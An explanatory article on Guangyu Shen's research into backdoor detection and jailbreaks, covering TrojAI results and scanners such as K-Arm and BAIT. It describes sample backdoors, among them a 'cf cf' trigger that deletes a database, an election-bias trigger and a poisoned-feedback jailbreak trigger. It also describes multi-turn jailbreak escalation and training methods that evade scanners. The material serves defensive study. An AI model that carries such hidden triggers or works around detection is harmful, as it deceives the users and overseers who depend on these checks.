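# Guangyu Shen's views on the security of deployed and open AI models

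## Who Guangyu Shen is and what the papers are about

Guangyu (Noah) Shen is a computer scientist who studies how attackers sabotage or trick AI models and how defenders can detect this in time. Shen earned a doctorate at Purdue University under Xiangyu Zhang and has worked at Google DeepMind since September 2026. Most of the papers are about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, or jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

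Three positions recur in these papers. Anyone who gets a model from someone else should scan it for hidden behaviour before trusting it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests hides its harmful knowledge without removing it. Each further level of access to a model, from reading its answers to holding a full copy, gives an attacker more ways to attack it.

### Career and competitions

Shen studied software engineering at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, moved to Purdue for a master's degree in 2018 and began a doctorate there in 2020. Shen's current homepage describes the job at DeepMind as identifying and mitigating "misaligned behaviors in frontier models", meaning cases where the most capable models act against their developers' intentions. The page also lists a contribution to the October 2026 safety report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The papers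 on backdoors and jailbreaks date from Shen's years at Purdue, so they represent the work of a university lab, not Google.

The same page lists first place in 14 of 20 rounds of TrojAI, a US government programme and competition in detecting backdoored models ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. According to Zhang, in a typical round the organisers provide hundreds of models, about half of them with a backdoor, the teams try to identify those, and a public leaderboard records the results. The models used for scoring stayed on servers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where teams could submit a detection program but could not inspect the models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*,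 trace how the rounds moved from image classifiers in 2020 to text classifiers, object detectors and malware detectors, and then to large language models after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023.

A team earned the 14 wins. An older homepage, from about early 2024, lists Shen as a core member of a group called Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, which had placed first in 12 rounds by then.

Shen's page also lists first place in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 contest among ten university teams on the safety of AI coding assistants. Some teams built bots that tried to get unsafe code out of an assistant, and others hardened the assistants against them. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025), Purdue won first place on the attacking side and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on the defending side, and each winning team received $250,000 to split among its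 members. Shen led the Purdue team with Xiangzhe Xu, another doctoral student.

### How far a joint paper speaks for one author

Shen's homepage lists six guest lectures at five American universities between February 2024 and November 2025, but no essays or opinion pieces. Searches found no slides or recordings of the lectures and no text of the dissertation. The only direct quotation found is in Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), where Shen says of the team's method: "Our approach was like crash testing for AI coding assistants." The comparison fits the papers, which tend to test a system by attacking it under realistic conditions, but it doesn't show how safe Shen thinks today's models are.

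Everything else has to come from joint papers, mainly from their introductions, threat models and conclusions, which are not equally good evidence of what somebody believes. Authors write an introduction partly to persuade reviewers that a problem is urgent, so its warnings may be stronger than the ones they would give in conversation. A threat model sets out what a security paper assumes the attacker and defender can see and do. For example, *BAIT*, a 2025 paper by Shen, Cheng and colleagues on finding backdoors in language models, assumes a defender who has twenty harmless prompts and no example of the attack. This shows that they thought the situation worth solving, but not how often they think it arises. Conclusions stay closest to what the authors measured, but are the least informative about anything wider.

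The papers are also joint work. *BAIT* has eleven authors and lists Shen and Siyuan Cheng as equal contributors. Its acknowledgements attribute the opinions in it to "the authors", meaning all eleven, and add that the US agencies that funded the work do not necessarily share them. Of the sixteen selected papers on Shen's homepage, Shen is first or equal first author on twelve. Zhang is last author on fifteen, the position usually given to the supervisor in computer science.

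Shen's name on a joint paper is good evidence that Shen accepts its main claims, but much weaker evidence that Shen would choose the same words or emphasis. The evidence is stronger where Shen is a lead author and the claim appears in several papers. It is weaker for *Make Them Spill the Beans!*, a jailbreak paper on which Zhuo Zhang is first author and Shen the second of five, and weakest for the TrojAI final report, where Shen is one of dozens of contributors from government, national laboratories, companies and universities. Repetition across these papers does not separate Shen's views from Xiangyu Zhang's, so the safest reading of a recurring claim is that it belongs to the lab and that Shen shares it.

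### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern. The example in *BAIT* is a news assistant with access to a database. When a user asks for a summary of the day's news, the assistant looks up the records and writes one, but if the same request ends in "cf cf", it outputs a command that deletes everything in the database.

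The string "cf cf" is the trigger, the secret pattern that activates the backdoor. The deletion command is the target, the output the attacker wants. Hardly anyone types "cf cf" by accident, so ordinary testing is unlikely to activate the backdoor, and the assistant looks sound until the attacker uses the trigger.

The person who types the trigger can be the victim rather than the attacker. Shen and colleagues also describe a chatbot that normally gives a neutral answer when asked whom to vote for. If the question contains both the word "Asian" and the tag "#election24#", it recommends a particular candidate, so the trigger singles out a group of people. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch in the picture and the target a wrong label, so that a car's camera system mistakes a stop sign for something else.

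Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the data a model learns from. For the news assistant, the attacker would add "cf cf" to the requests in the doctored examples and replace the answers with the deletion command. Training then teaches the model to produce the target wherever the trigger appears and to answer normally everywhere else. The poison rate is the doctored share of the data, or M/N for M doctored examples among N in all. If 10 of 1,000 examples are doctored, the poison rate is 1%.

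Shen and colleagues used poison rates between 1% and 10% for most of the models they poisoned themselves. Reese and colleagues cite other attacks that work at rates as low as 0.005%, or one example in twenty thousand.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware, which can also come with a model. An attacker can hide malware in a model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads them, and conventional malware scanners are the first defence against this. A backdoor is in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, so there is no malicious line of code to look for.

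This is why Shen and co-authors work on backdoor scanning, which means examining a finished model, without seeing any poisoned example, to decide whether it has a backdoor. TrojAI concentrated on the same task because many organisations get their models from vendors or public collections and never see the training data. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could download a model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, train it a little further to add a backdoor, and upload it under a similar name.

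A scanner can look for either the attack's trigger or its target output. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces many clean inputs to one output. K-Arm, which Shen and co-authors published in 2021, is an example. *BAIT* uses target inversion, which searches a language model for the attacker's output text and leaves the trigger unknown.

### Safety alignment and jailbreaks

Safety alignment is training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a question about how to break into a neighbour's car. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-aligned model comply anyway. For example, someone might ask for a scene in a crime novel where an old thief explains to an apprentice how to break into a car, and get working instructions. Amazon reports that the winning attackers in the Nova contest began with innocent requests and introduced the malicious purpose step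 by step, which worked far better than a single message.

Unlike a backdoor, which requires an attacker to get at the model or its training data before the user does, a jailbreak works on a model that nobody has tampered with, and anyone who can type can attempt one. A buyer who finds a backdoor therefore learns something about the supplier or the supplier's own suppliers, while a successful jailbreak points to a limit of the safety training. Shen's two main jailbreak papers, both available as preprints by early 2024, are about what an aligned model retains even when it refuses to answer.

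The two kinds of attack can also be combined in one model. Reese and colleagues review an experiment in which researchers mislabelled about 5% of the human ratings used to teach a model good behaviour. This created a trigger that switched off the model's refusals for any request. Passing ordinary safety tests would not rule out such a backdoor, because the model refuses as it should until the trigger appears.

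### How a model picks its words, and who can watch

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write the next token, it first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B, one of the models in *BAIT*, and 256,000 in Google's Gemma-7B. A standard formula turns the logits into output probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1. The probability that token i comes next is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The system picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

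In an example from *BAIT*, Shen and colleagues gave a model twenty different requests, made each answer begin with "We", and averaged the probabilities for the next token. The average was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A system that always picks the most likely token from these averages would write "We are", and the text alone would not show that "have" was a fairly close second.

How much a person can see of this process depends on their level of access.

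| Level of access | What the user sees | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The finished answer | A chatbot on a website or in an app |
| Text with output probabilities | The answer, and how likely the model made the candidate tokens at each step | A paid programming interface that returns probabilities along with the text |
| Full access to the weights | Every number in the model, and so every probability and every intermediate result | An open model on the user's own computer |

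Many commercial services offer only the access in the top row, where users reach the model through text alone. *Probe Before You Talk* is about defending deployed language models of this kind against backdoors that undo safety alignment. Access in the middle row varies. When Shen and colleagues scanned three OpenAI models, the company's interface returned only the twenty most likely tokens at each step, a tiny part of the full list. In the bottom row, a user can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. An attacker can use gradients to guide the search for a jailbreak, while someone with text alone has to use trial and error.

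Defenders also benefit from access to a model. Most earlier scanners that search for a trigger need the model's weights. *BAIT* needs only output probabilities, but a company that withholds these to hinder attackers also prevents its customers from running the scan.

### Two measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. A backdoor that produces its target output for 83 of 100 prompts containing the trigger has a rate of 83%. ROC-AUC, a measure for detectors, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

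TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which gave a heavy penalty for confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues recall that teams spent much of their time adjusting how much confidence their programs reported. The organisers switched to ROC-AUC so that the score would reflect how well a detector could tell trojaned models from clean ones. ROC-AUC suits a competition, where there are many models to rank. Someone who has downloaded a single model has no others to rank it against, so they need a cut-off score, which even a high ROC-AUC does not provide.

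## Detection tests on image and text classifiers

Shen's scanning papers from 2021 to 2024 are about how to decide whether to trust a single finished model. Most of the models in these papers are classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, such as the type of road sign in a photograph or the mood of a film review.

### The case for scanning

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a scanner for a defender who has only the model and fewer than 20 clean images per class. Such a defender learns very little from ordinary checks, because a backdoor does not appear as suspicious code or cause errors on clean data.

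Four later papers apply the same idea to other kinds of model, and two of them explicitly state that the danger lies in models from third parties. *PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper on text classifiers by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes an attacker who can plant a backdoor in a model and "publish it online", and a defender who scans a model "from the wild" before using it. *ODSCAN* (2024), by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, describes a backdoored model that is "uploaded to a model hub and later downloaded".

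This concern is implicit in the other two papers, *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), whose method is called DBS, and *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). Both assume a defender who has the full model, a few clean samples and no poisoned ones. That fits the recipient of someone else's model much better than a developer, who would normally have the training data.

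The models in all five papers come from TrojAI or from attacks that researchers carried out themselves. The tests therefore measure how well scanners find backdoors, but not how common backdoors are among the models people download.

### How K-Arm searches for a trigger

K-Arm uses trigger inversion on image classifiers. It takes a possible target label and searches for a patch that makes the model give that label to clean images of other things. The patch consists of a pattern P, which holds the colours, and a mask M, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the picture. Stamping the patch on an image x gives

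x̂ = (1 − M)·x + M·P.

K-Arm then uses gradients to adjust P and M so that they minimise

L(t, F(x̂)) + α‖M‖₁.

The first term is small when the model F gives the stamped images the target label t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the size of the patch. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. K-Arm accepts a patch if at least 99% of the stamped images get the target label, and then looks for a smaller one.

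Finding a patch is weak evidence of a backdoor, because even a clean model has a patch for every label. For example, a large enough picture of a stop sign will make a model label most images as stop signs. In a poisoned model, the attacker has trained the model to switch to the target label whenever one small mark appears, so that label needs a much smaller patch than the others. K-Arm reports a backdoor if the smallest patch it finds is below a fixed size, measured by the sum of the mask. The cut-off is 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

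The difficulty is the number of searches. A universal backdoor makes the model classify images of every class as the target class, so a model with N classes has N candidates of this kind. A label-specific backdoor affects images of only one victim class, which adds N(N − 1) candidates, one for every ordered pair of classes. The total is N², or 25 candidates for the five-class models of TrojAI's first round, 529 for a model with 23 classes, and a million for one with 1,000. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner that checks every candidate, could not finish a 23-class model within 15 hours.

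Trying every candidate briefly and continuing only with those that have the smallest patches reduces computation, but it can discard the true target, whose patch may start out larger than most of the others. Shen and colleagues found that this approach classified only 58% of models correctly on average, little better than chance.

K-Arm does not commit so early. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. Each candidate is an arm, and each pull is a short round of optimisation to shrink its patch. After two rounds on every arm, K-Arm chooses one arm at a time, taking the one with the highest score with probability 0.7 and a random one otherwise.

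The score adds the rate at which the patch has shrunk so far to a term that grows as the patch gets smaller. The rate matters most at first, when the patches are large, and the size matters most later. The patch for a clean label often shrinks a little and then stops, so its score drops and the search moves to other labels. The random picks give the true target another chance if it started badly.

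Even two rounds on each of a million arms would take too long, so K-Arm first discards unpromising candidates. Poisoning teaches the model to link the target with images of many other classes. Some of that link remains without the trigger, so the target's logit tends to be high even on clean images. When looking for a universal backdoor, K-Arm keeps a label only if its logit ranks in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. This reduced 1,000 candidate targets to 20 on ImageNet models. Across TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, it cut the average scanning time from 1,773 seconds to 138, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%.

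### Telling backdoors from natural features

Some small patches can change a classifier's label even when no one has planted a backdoor. A dog's nose added to a picture of a cat may be enough to get the label "dog", because the two animals look alike. In one clean model from TrojAI's fourth round, K-Arm got one kind of sign classified as another by adding a few marks that resembled the second sign's central symbol. A test based only on patch size would flag that model as backdoored.

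K-Arm distinguishes planted backdoors from natural similarity between classes by searching in both directions. A small patch can turn either of two naturally similar classes into the other, but a planted backdoor usually works in only one direction, and turning the target back into the victim takes a much larger patch. K-Arm divides the score for one direction by the score for the reverse, and a high ratio points to a backdoor. Shen and colleagues use this check only for label-specific backdoors, because natural features rarely resemble universal ones. The check raised average accuracy in rounds 2 to 4 from 78% to 89%.

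False alarms were a general problem in those rounds. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that existing scanners could flag hundreds of clean models. Their method removed 78 to 100% of these false alarms, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

Whether a natural feature should count as a false alarm depends on what the user wants to know. Shen and colleagues argue that errors caused by natural features are inevitable and that a model should not be blamed for them. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and warn that an attacker can exploit them just like planted ones. The symmetry check helps show whether somebody tampered with a model, but a model that passes may still be easy to fool with a small sticker.

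### Results in TrojAI rounds 1 to 4

Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on 3,231 models from the training sets of the first four rounds, where the organisers had disclosed which models were backdoored. They left out backdoors triggered by a photo filter because some rival methods could not handle them. The leaderboard results come from separate hidden models and include these backdoors.

| Round | K-Arm accuracy, training models | Best rival's accuracy | K-Arm ROC-AUC, hidden models | Leaderboard rank |
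|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 89% | 62% | 0.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 91% | 71% | 0.91 | 1 |
| 4 | 89% | 79% | 0.90 | 2 |

The accuracy figures for rounds 2 to 4 are for the full method, with pre-screening and the symmetry check. K-Arm came second in round 2 even though its ROC-AUC was higher than the winner's (0.90 against 0.89), because the leaderboard ranked teams by cross-entropy.

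Accuracy of about 90% is a strong result when roughly half the models are backdoored, but it would be much less useful if backdoors were rare. Suppose a scanner misjudges one in ten clean models and one in ten backdoored ones, and 10 of 10,000 downloaded models have a backdoor. It would catch nine of the ten but also flag 999 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

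K-Arm also never singled out the true target in roughly 10% of the backdoored models tested, a problem Shen and colleagues left to future work. They took 100 backdoored models from each round and tracked how the size of the true target's patch compared with the others. The true target's patch was the smallest in 60 to 70% of the models after the first two rounds of optimisation, and in about 90% by the end.

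### Text classifiers and object detectors

Searching for triggers is harder in text than in images, because a program can change a pixel's colour slightly but can't move partway from one word to another. In one TrojAI model, the trigger was the word "immensity". A search over the numbers the model uses to represent words found a combination that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked only a quarter of the time.

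DBS deals with this by treating each word of the trigger as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, which has 30,522 tokens in Google's BERT model. It divides every score by a temperature λ, then computes the weights with the formula that turns logits into output probabilities. A high temperature makes the blend even and the search smooth, while a low one puts almost all the weight on one token. DBS lowers the temperature as long as the blend keeps changing the labels, and raises it again if the search gets stuck. It correctly classified between 90% and 98% of the models in rounds 6 to 8, but later did much worse on large language models.

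PICCOLO looks for words that are likely to be part of a trigger, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, so it does not need the exact trigger. Liu and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models and first place in rounds 6 and 7.

Object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each thing in a picture, are also hard to test. A typical detector considers thousands of boxes for each image, and a trigger may affect only a few. In one backdoored model that Shen and colleagues examined, the trigger affected about 10 of the 84 boxes around the victim object, so averaging over all of them hid the effect. Django gives more weight to the boxes closest to changing their label. Its average ROC-AUC on 168 models was 0.913, compared with about 0.59 for earlier methods.

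ODSCAN also covers triggers that make a non-existent object appear or move a bounding box to the wrong place. It scored 0.926 in round 13, where the runner-up scored 0.763.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, but that a detector for one type of AI often fails on another. Shen's papers fit both findings because the basic idea carried over from images to text and object detection, but each move required a new search method.

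### What the competition could measure

Teams were scored on hidden models, but these came from the same distribution as the training models, so teams knew what to look for. Shen and colleagues set the cut-off for DBS using a quarter of the training models for each task. Someone who downloads a single model does not have such a set.

The design of a round could also favour one type of detector. According to Liu and colleagues, many triggers in round 5 appeared in both the training and the test models, so a program could do well by learning those triggers. Cheng and colleagues argue that round 10 helped detectors trained on example models because it used one set of images and only two model designs. ODSCAN came second in that round and first in the more varied round 13.

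A high score therefore shows that a scanner can find the organisers' kinds of backdoor in models like the ones they supplied. Scores are also a fair way to compare methods on that task. A high score is much weaker evidence that a scanner would succeed against an attacker who has studied it.

### Attackers who know the method

Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm against an attack designed to evade it, using ten models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained the models to keep the target class's logit low on clean images, so that pre-screening would discard the true target. As they gave this goal more weight in training, detection fell from 100% to 40%, but the models' accuracy also fell, from 80% to 65.5%. At the highest weight, the backdoor stopped working.

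A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might still reject the weakened model. But this attack targeted only pre-screening, and the paper leaves open how to attack the search itself, so the result does not measure the worst an informed attacker could do.

The corresponding test of DBS also showed a trade-off. Shen and colleagues trained text classifiers so that the trigger worked less decisively and was harder to recognise. At a moderate setting, DBS still classified 80 to 85% of the models correctly, and the backdoor worked on 79 to 85% of attempts. At the strongest setting, DBS classified 55 to 65% correctly, where 50% is chance, but the backdoor worked on 43 to 53% of attempts, which would still be enough for some attackers.

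Django did not reliably detect a backdoor in an object detector that Shen and colleagues had trained to be only 51% confident in the wrong label when the trigger was present. The model's performance on clean images hardly changed. The attack succeeded every time if the user accepted labels with at least 10% confidence, but only 4% of the time if the user required at least 80%.

### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

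Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some attackers can avoid detection altogether under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key for altering any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

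In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h, and the attacker's training produces a classifier h̃ together with a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h, where "efficient" means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the model.

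They prove this for two levels of access. If the defender can only send inputs and read the answers, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The defender cannot find any input on which the original and altered classifiers give different answers. The method uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key.

The other result holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

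If those assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor, so a clean scan can never guarantee that a model has none. Scanners like K-Arm can still be useful. The first result does not apply to them because they have access to the weights, and the models in TrojAI are much more complex than those in the second result. The proofs also do not rely on poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that attacks based on poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable".

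A later proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports a related point about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on a certain number of examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. But someone scanning a downloaded model has no examples of the trigger, so the proof does not guarantee that a scanner will succeed.

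The gap matters because the attackers in *PICCOLO* and *ODSCAN* can control the whole training process, not just poison the data. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Their conclusion supports Shen's distrust of outside models but weakens the case for relying on a scan to restore trust.

They also discuss defences that do not depend on detection. A trainer could prove that every training step, including the choice of random numbers, was done correctly, but this would take far more work than training alone. A user could add random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes, but an attacker who expected the noise could design the backdoor to survive it.

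Removing a backdoor is easier once a scanner has found it. Shen and colleagues used the triggers that DBS recovered to retrain 60 text classifiers, which cut average attack success from at least 95% to below 10% on each task. TrojAI added rounds on removal in 2024, but Reese and colleagues still describe removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem.

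## Theory and experiments on backdoored language models

The scanners that did well on classifiers depend on a short list of possible targets, but a language model's target can be any text. One example in *BAIT*, "Micheal! He is the best", is seven tokens long. LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ texts of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹.

### Why trigger inversion failed

Finding the trigger would be hard even for a defender who knew the target. The trigger has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order, and one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

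Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target together. Their program adjusts a candidate trigger until the model gives similar next-token probabilities on every prompt, then fixes the most likely token as the next token of the target. It repeats this for each later token, while checking that the trigger still produces the earlier ones. They tested it on a LLaMA2-7B model they had poisoned with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". The true trigger and target would have given an error of about 0.1, but four search methods were stuck at around 4.5 after 1,000 updates.

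Five methods adapted in this way averaged a ROC-AUC of about 0.61 on 122 models, roughly half of them backdoored. DBS, which had done well on text classifiers, scored 0.64. None of the five was designed for an unknown target text, so these scores are evidence against the adaptation but don't rule out other trigger searches.

### How BAIT finds the target

BAIT looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the text before it, including the part of the answer it has already written. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears. The model also learns that "Click" is followed by the rest of that sentence, and this link often holds without the trigger. If a scanner starts the answer to a harmless question with "Click", a backdoored model tends to produce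 the attacker's text whatever the question is, while a clean model's continuation depends on the question.

BAIT takes twenty harmless prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and calculates the entropy of the average,

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the entropy reaches 1.0, BAIT drops that first token. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most likely token and continues. If it is between 0.5 and 1.0, BAIT tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most certain. BAIT stops after 20 tokens or at the end of the answer.

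Looking ahead helps because an average over only twenty prompts is rough. In the earlier example, where "We are" seemed more likely than "We have", the attacker's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Always choosing the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", so the scan missed the backdoor. But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so looking one token ahead found the right text. In a test on ten models, the full method raised the ROC-AUC from 0.7 to 1.0.

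The Q-score of a recovered text is the average probability of its tokens. BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score it finds is above 0.9, a fixed cut-off that also works for a single model.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Shen and colleagues support the method with a lower bound, Theorem 4.4 in their paper. Q(t) is the average probability that the model produces token t of the target when the answer already contains the tokens before it. For every token after the first,

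Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1)].

Here ε is the poison rate, m is the number of tokens in the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability of the correct answer on clean training examples.

The paper's worked example is a LLaMA3-8B model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The lower bound on the probability of the correct target token is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth and last. A token with a probability above one half must be the most likely one, so a scanner that starts with the right first token can recover the whole target.

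The 0.0000013 stands for clean examples whose answers begin with the same token as the target. Because it is so small, an answer that begins this way almost certainly belongs to a poisoned example, even though only one example in a hundred is poisoned. The poison rate therefore nearly cancels out, and at a rate of 0.01% the bound for the last token would still be 0.77, provided the attack worked equally well. The strength of the backdoor matters much more, and the bound would drop to 0.27 if α were 0.3.

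The theorem assumes that the trigger and target appear only in poisoned examples, and that the model learns every token of an answer about equally well. The proof also assumes that on clean prompts the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over all other tokens. This last assumption is doubtful if the target starts with a common word such as "We". If the model gave that word a 1% chance on clean prompts, the formula would yield 0.35 for the last token instead of 0.78.

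The proof also has a gap. It treats the presence of the trigger as something to be inferred from the start of the answer, even though the prompt is part of the model's input and a scanner's prompts do not contain the trigger. The proof therefore does not rule out a model that continues the target only after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The theorem makes the effect plausible, but the evidence that it occurs is experimental. In four poisoned models, the measured probabilities were close to the bound when α was near 1 and further from it when α was 0.8.

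### Detection results

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. The often-quoted average of 0.98 covers 122 of them.

| Models | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 122 | Average ROC-AUC of 0.98 |
| Larger open models, up to 70 billion parameters | 20 | ROC-AUC of 1.00 |
| Models for testing four newer attacks | 8 | Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94 if poisoned, 0.23 to 0.57 if clean |
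| Poisoned OpenAI models | 3 | Q-scores above 0.99 |

The researchers had poisoned the three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, using 20 doctored examples among 200 for each model. BAIT found all three from output probabilities alone. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered the attacker's file-deletion command exactly. Three clean models fine-tuned the same way scored far below the cut-off.

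The published error rates correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm among the 122 models. This is much better than K-Arm's record on image classifiers, but only about 60 of the models were clean, which is too few to measure the very low false-alarm rate a scanner needs if backdoors are rare.

BAIT also came first in TrojAI's round 19, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. According to the Purdue team's account in the TrojAI final report, it repeated that score on a revised set of test models on the first attempt, without tuning. This is some evidence that the team had not fitted it to one test set. But Reese and colleagues show that the best entries of four teams all reached 1.00, so the round was too easy to distinguish between them. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a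 conversation.

### Weaker and stronger training

Round 19 included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst of the four dropped to roughly chance. They do not name that detector, so it may or may not have been BAIT. In an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

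An attacker can choose how strongly to train a backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested DBS, PICCOLO and a third detector on small text classifiers. They trained some backdoors gently, using few poisoned examples and stopping as soon as the backdoor worked 70% of the time. They trained others heavily, using a high learning rate and going through the data 200 times. Each approach made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons with ordinary training.

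Heavy and gentle training hide a backdoor in different ways. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so a gradient-based search has no signal when it is close. After gentle training, the search can still reach the trigger, but the model responds too weakly for the trigger to stand out.

The study did not include BAIT, and only some of its findings are likely to apply to it. BAIT does not follow gradients towards a trigger, and heavy training should make the target text more certain and therefore easier to find. Gentle training is the more serious concern, because the bound in Theorem 4.4 falls quickly as the backdoor gets weaker.

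### Targets that vary

BAIT was designed for attacks that always produce the same text. Shen and colleagues tested two ways to evade it. In the first, they inserted fragments of the target into harmless answers, so that "Click" might be followed by a line of a haiku. This counter-training teaches the model not to continue the target without the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Counter-examples | Attack success rate | Q-score | Quality score on clean prompts |
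|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0.35 | 11.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 83% | 0.93 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 91% | 0.89 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 0.76 | 6.4 |

At 20%, the model fell just below the cut-off of 0.9, but its quality score was a third lower than the clean model's. It also produced the target without the trigger on about one prompt in ten, which could reveal the attack. Much of the loss in quality had already occurred at 10%, where BAIT detected the backdoor, so an attacker willing to accept that loss would have to accept only a little more to avoid detection. A lower cut-off would catch these models, at the risk of more false alarms.

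The researchers also trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same target. At a poison rate of 10%, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT classified both models as clean. Shen and colleagues consider these backdoors less harmful because they worked only about half the time, but that may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly. At a poison rate of 20%, the backdoors worked on more than 90% of attempts, and BAIT detected both.

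These were variations on one sentence. Many attacks instead aim at a type of behaviour, such as answering any harmful request, so the output changes with every prompt. The attack paper *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor of this kind in the one model tested.

The wording also varies in code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on 84 models they had poisoned to write insecure code. They made the task easier by giving BAIT the correct first token. It recovered the target in 36 models, produced a wrong one in 24 and stopped early in the other 24. The same security flaw can appear with different file and variable names, which BAIT treats as different text. Clean code is often repetitive, and BAIT can mistake this repetition for an attack. For example, a clean model may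 list the months in the same way every time after the word "month".

Their own scanner, CodeScan, starts from BAIT's idea of trying every first token but compares the structure of the resulting code and ignores the names in it. A separate language model then checks whether the recurring structure contains a security flaw. Given the first token, CodeScan recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models. It needs only the text the model generates, but the user must say in advance which kinds of flaw to look for. The comparison favours CodeScan because it was built for code, and the BAIT paper never claimed to cover such attacks. Still, the comparison shows that a low Q-score is weak evidence that a coding model is safe.

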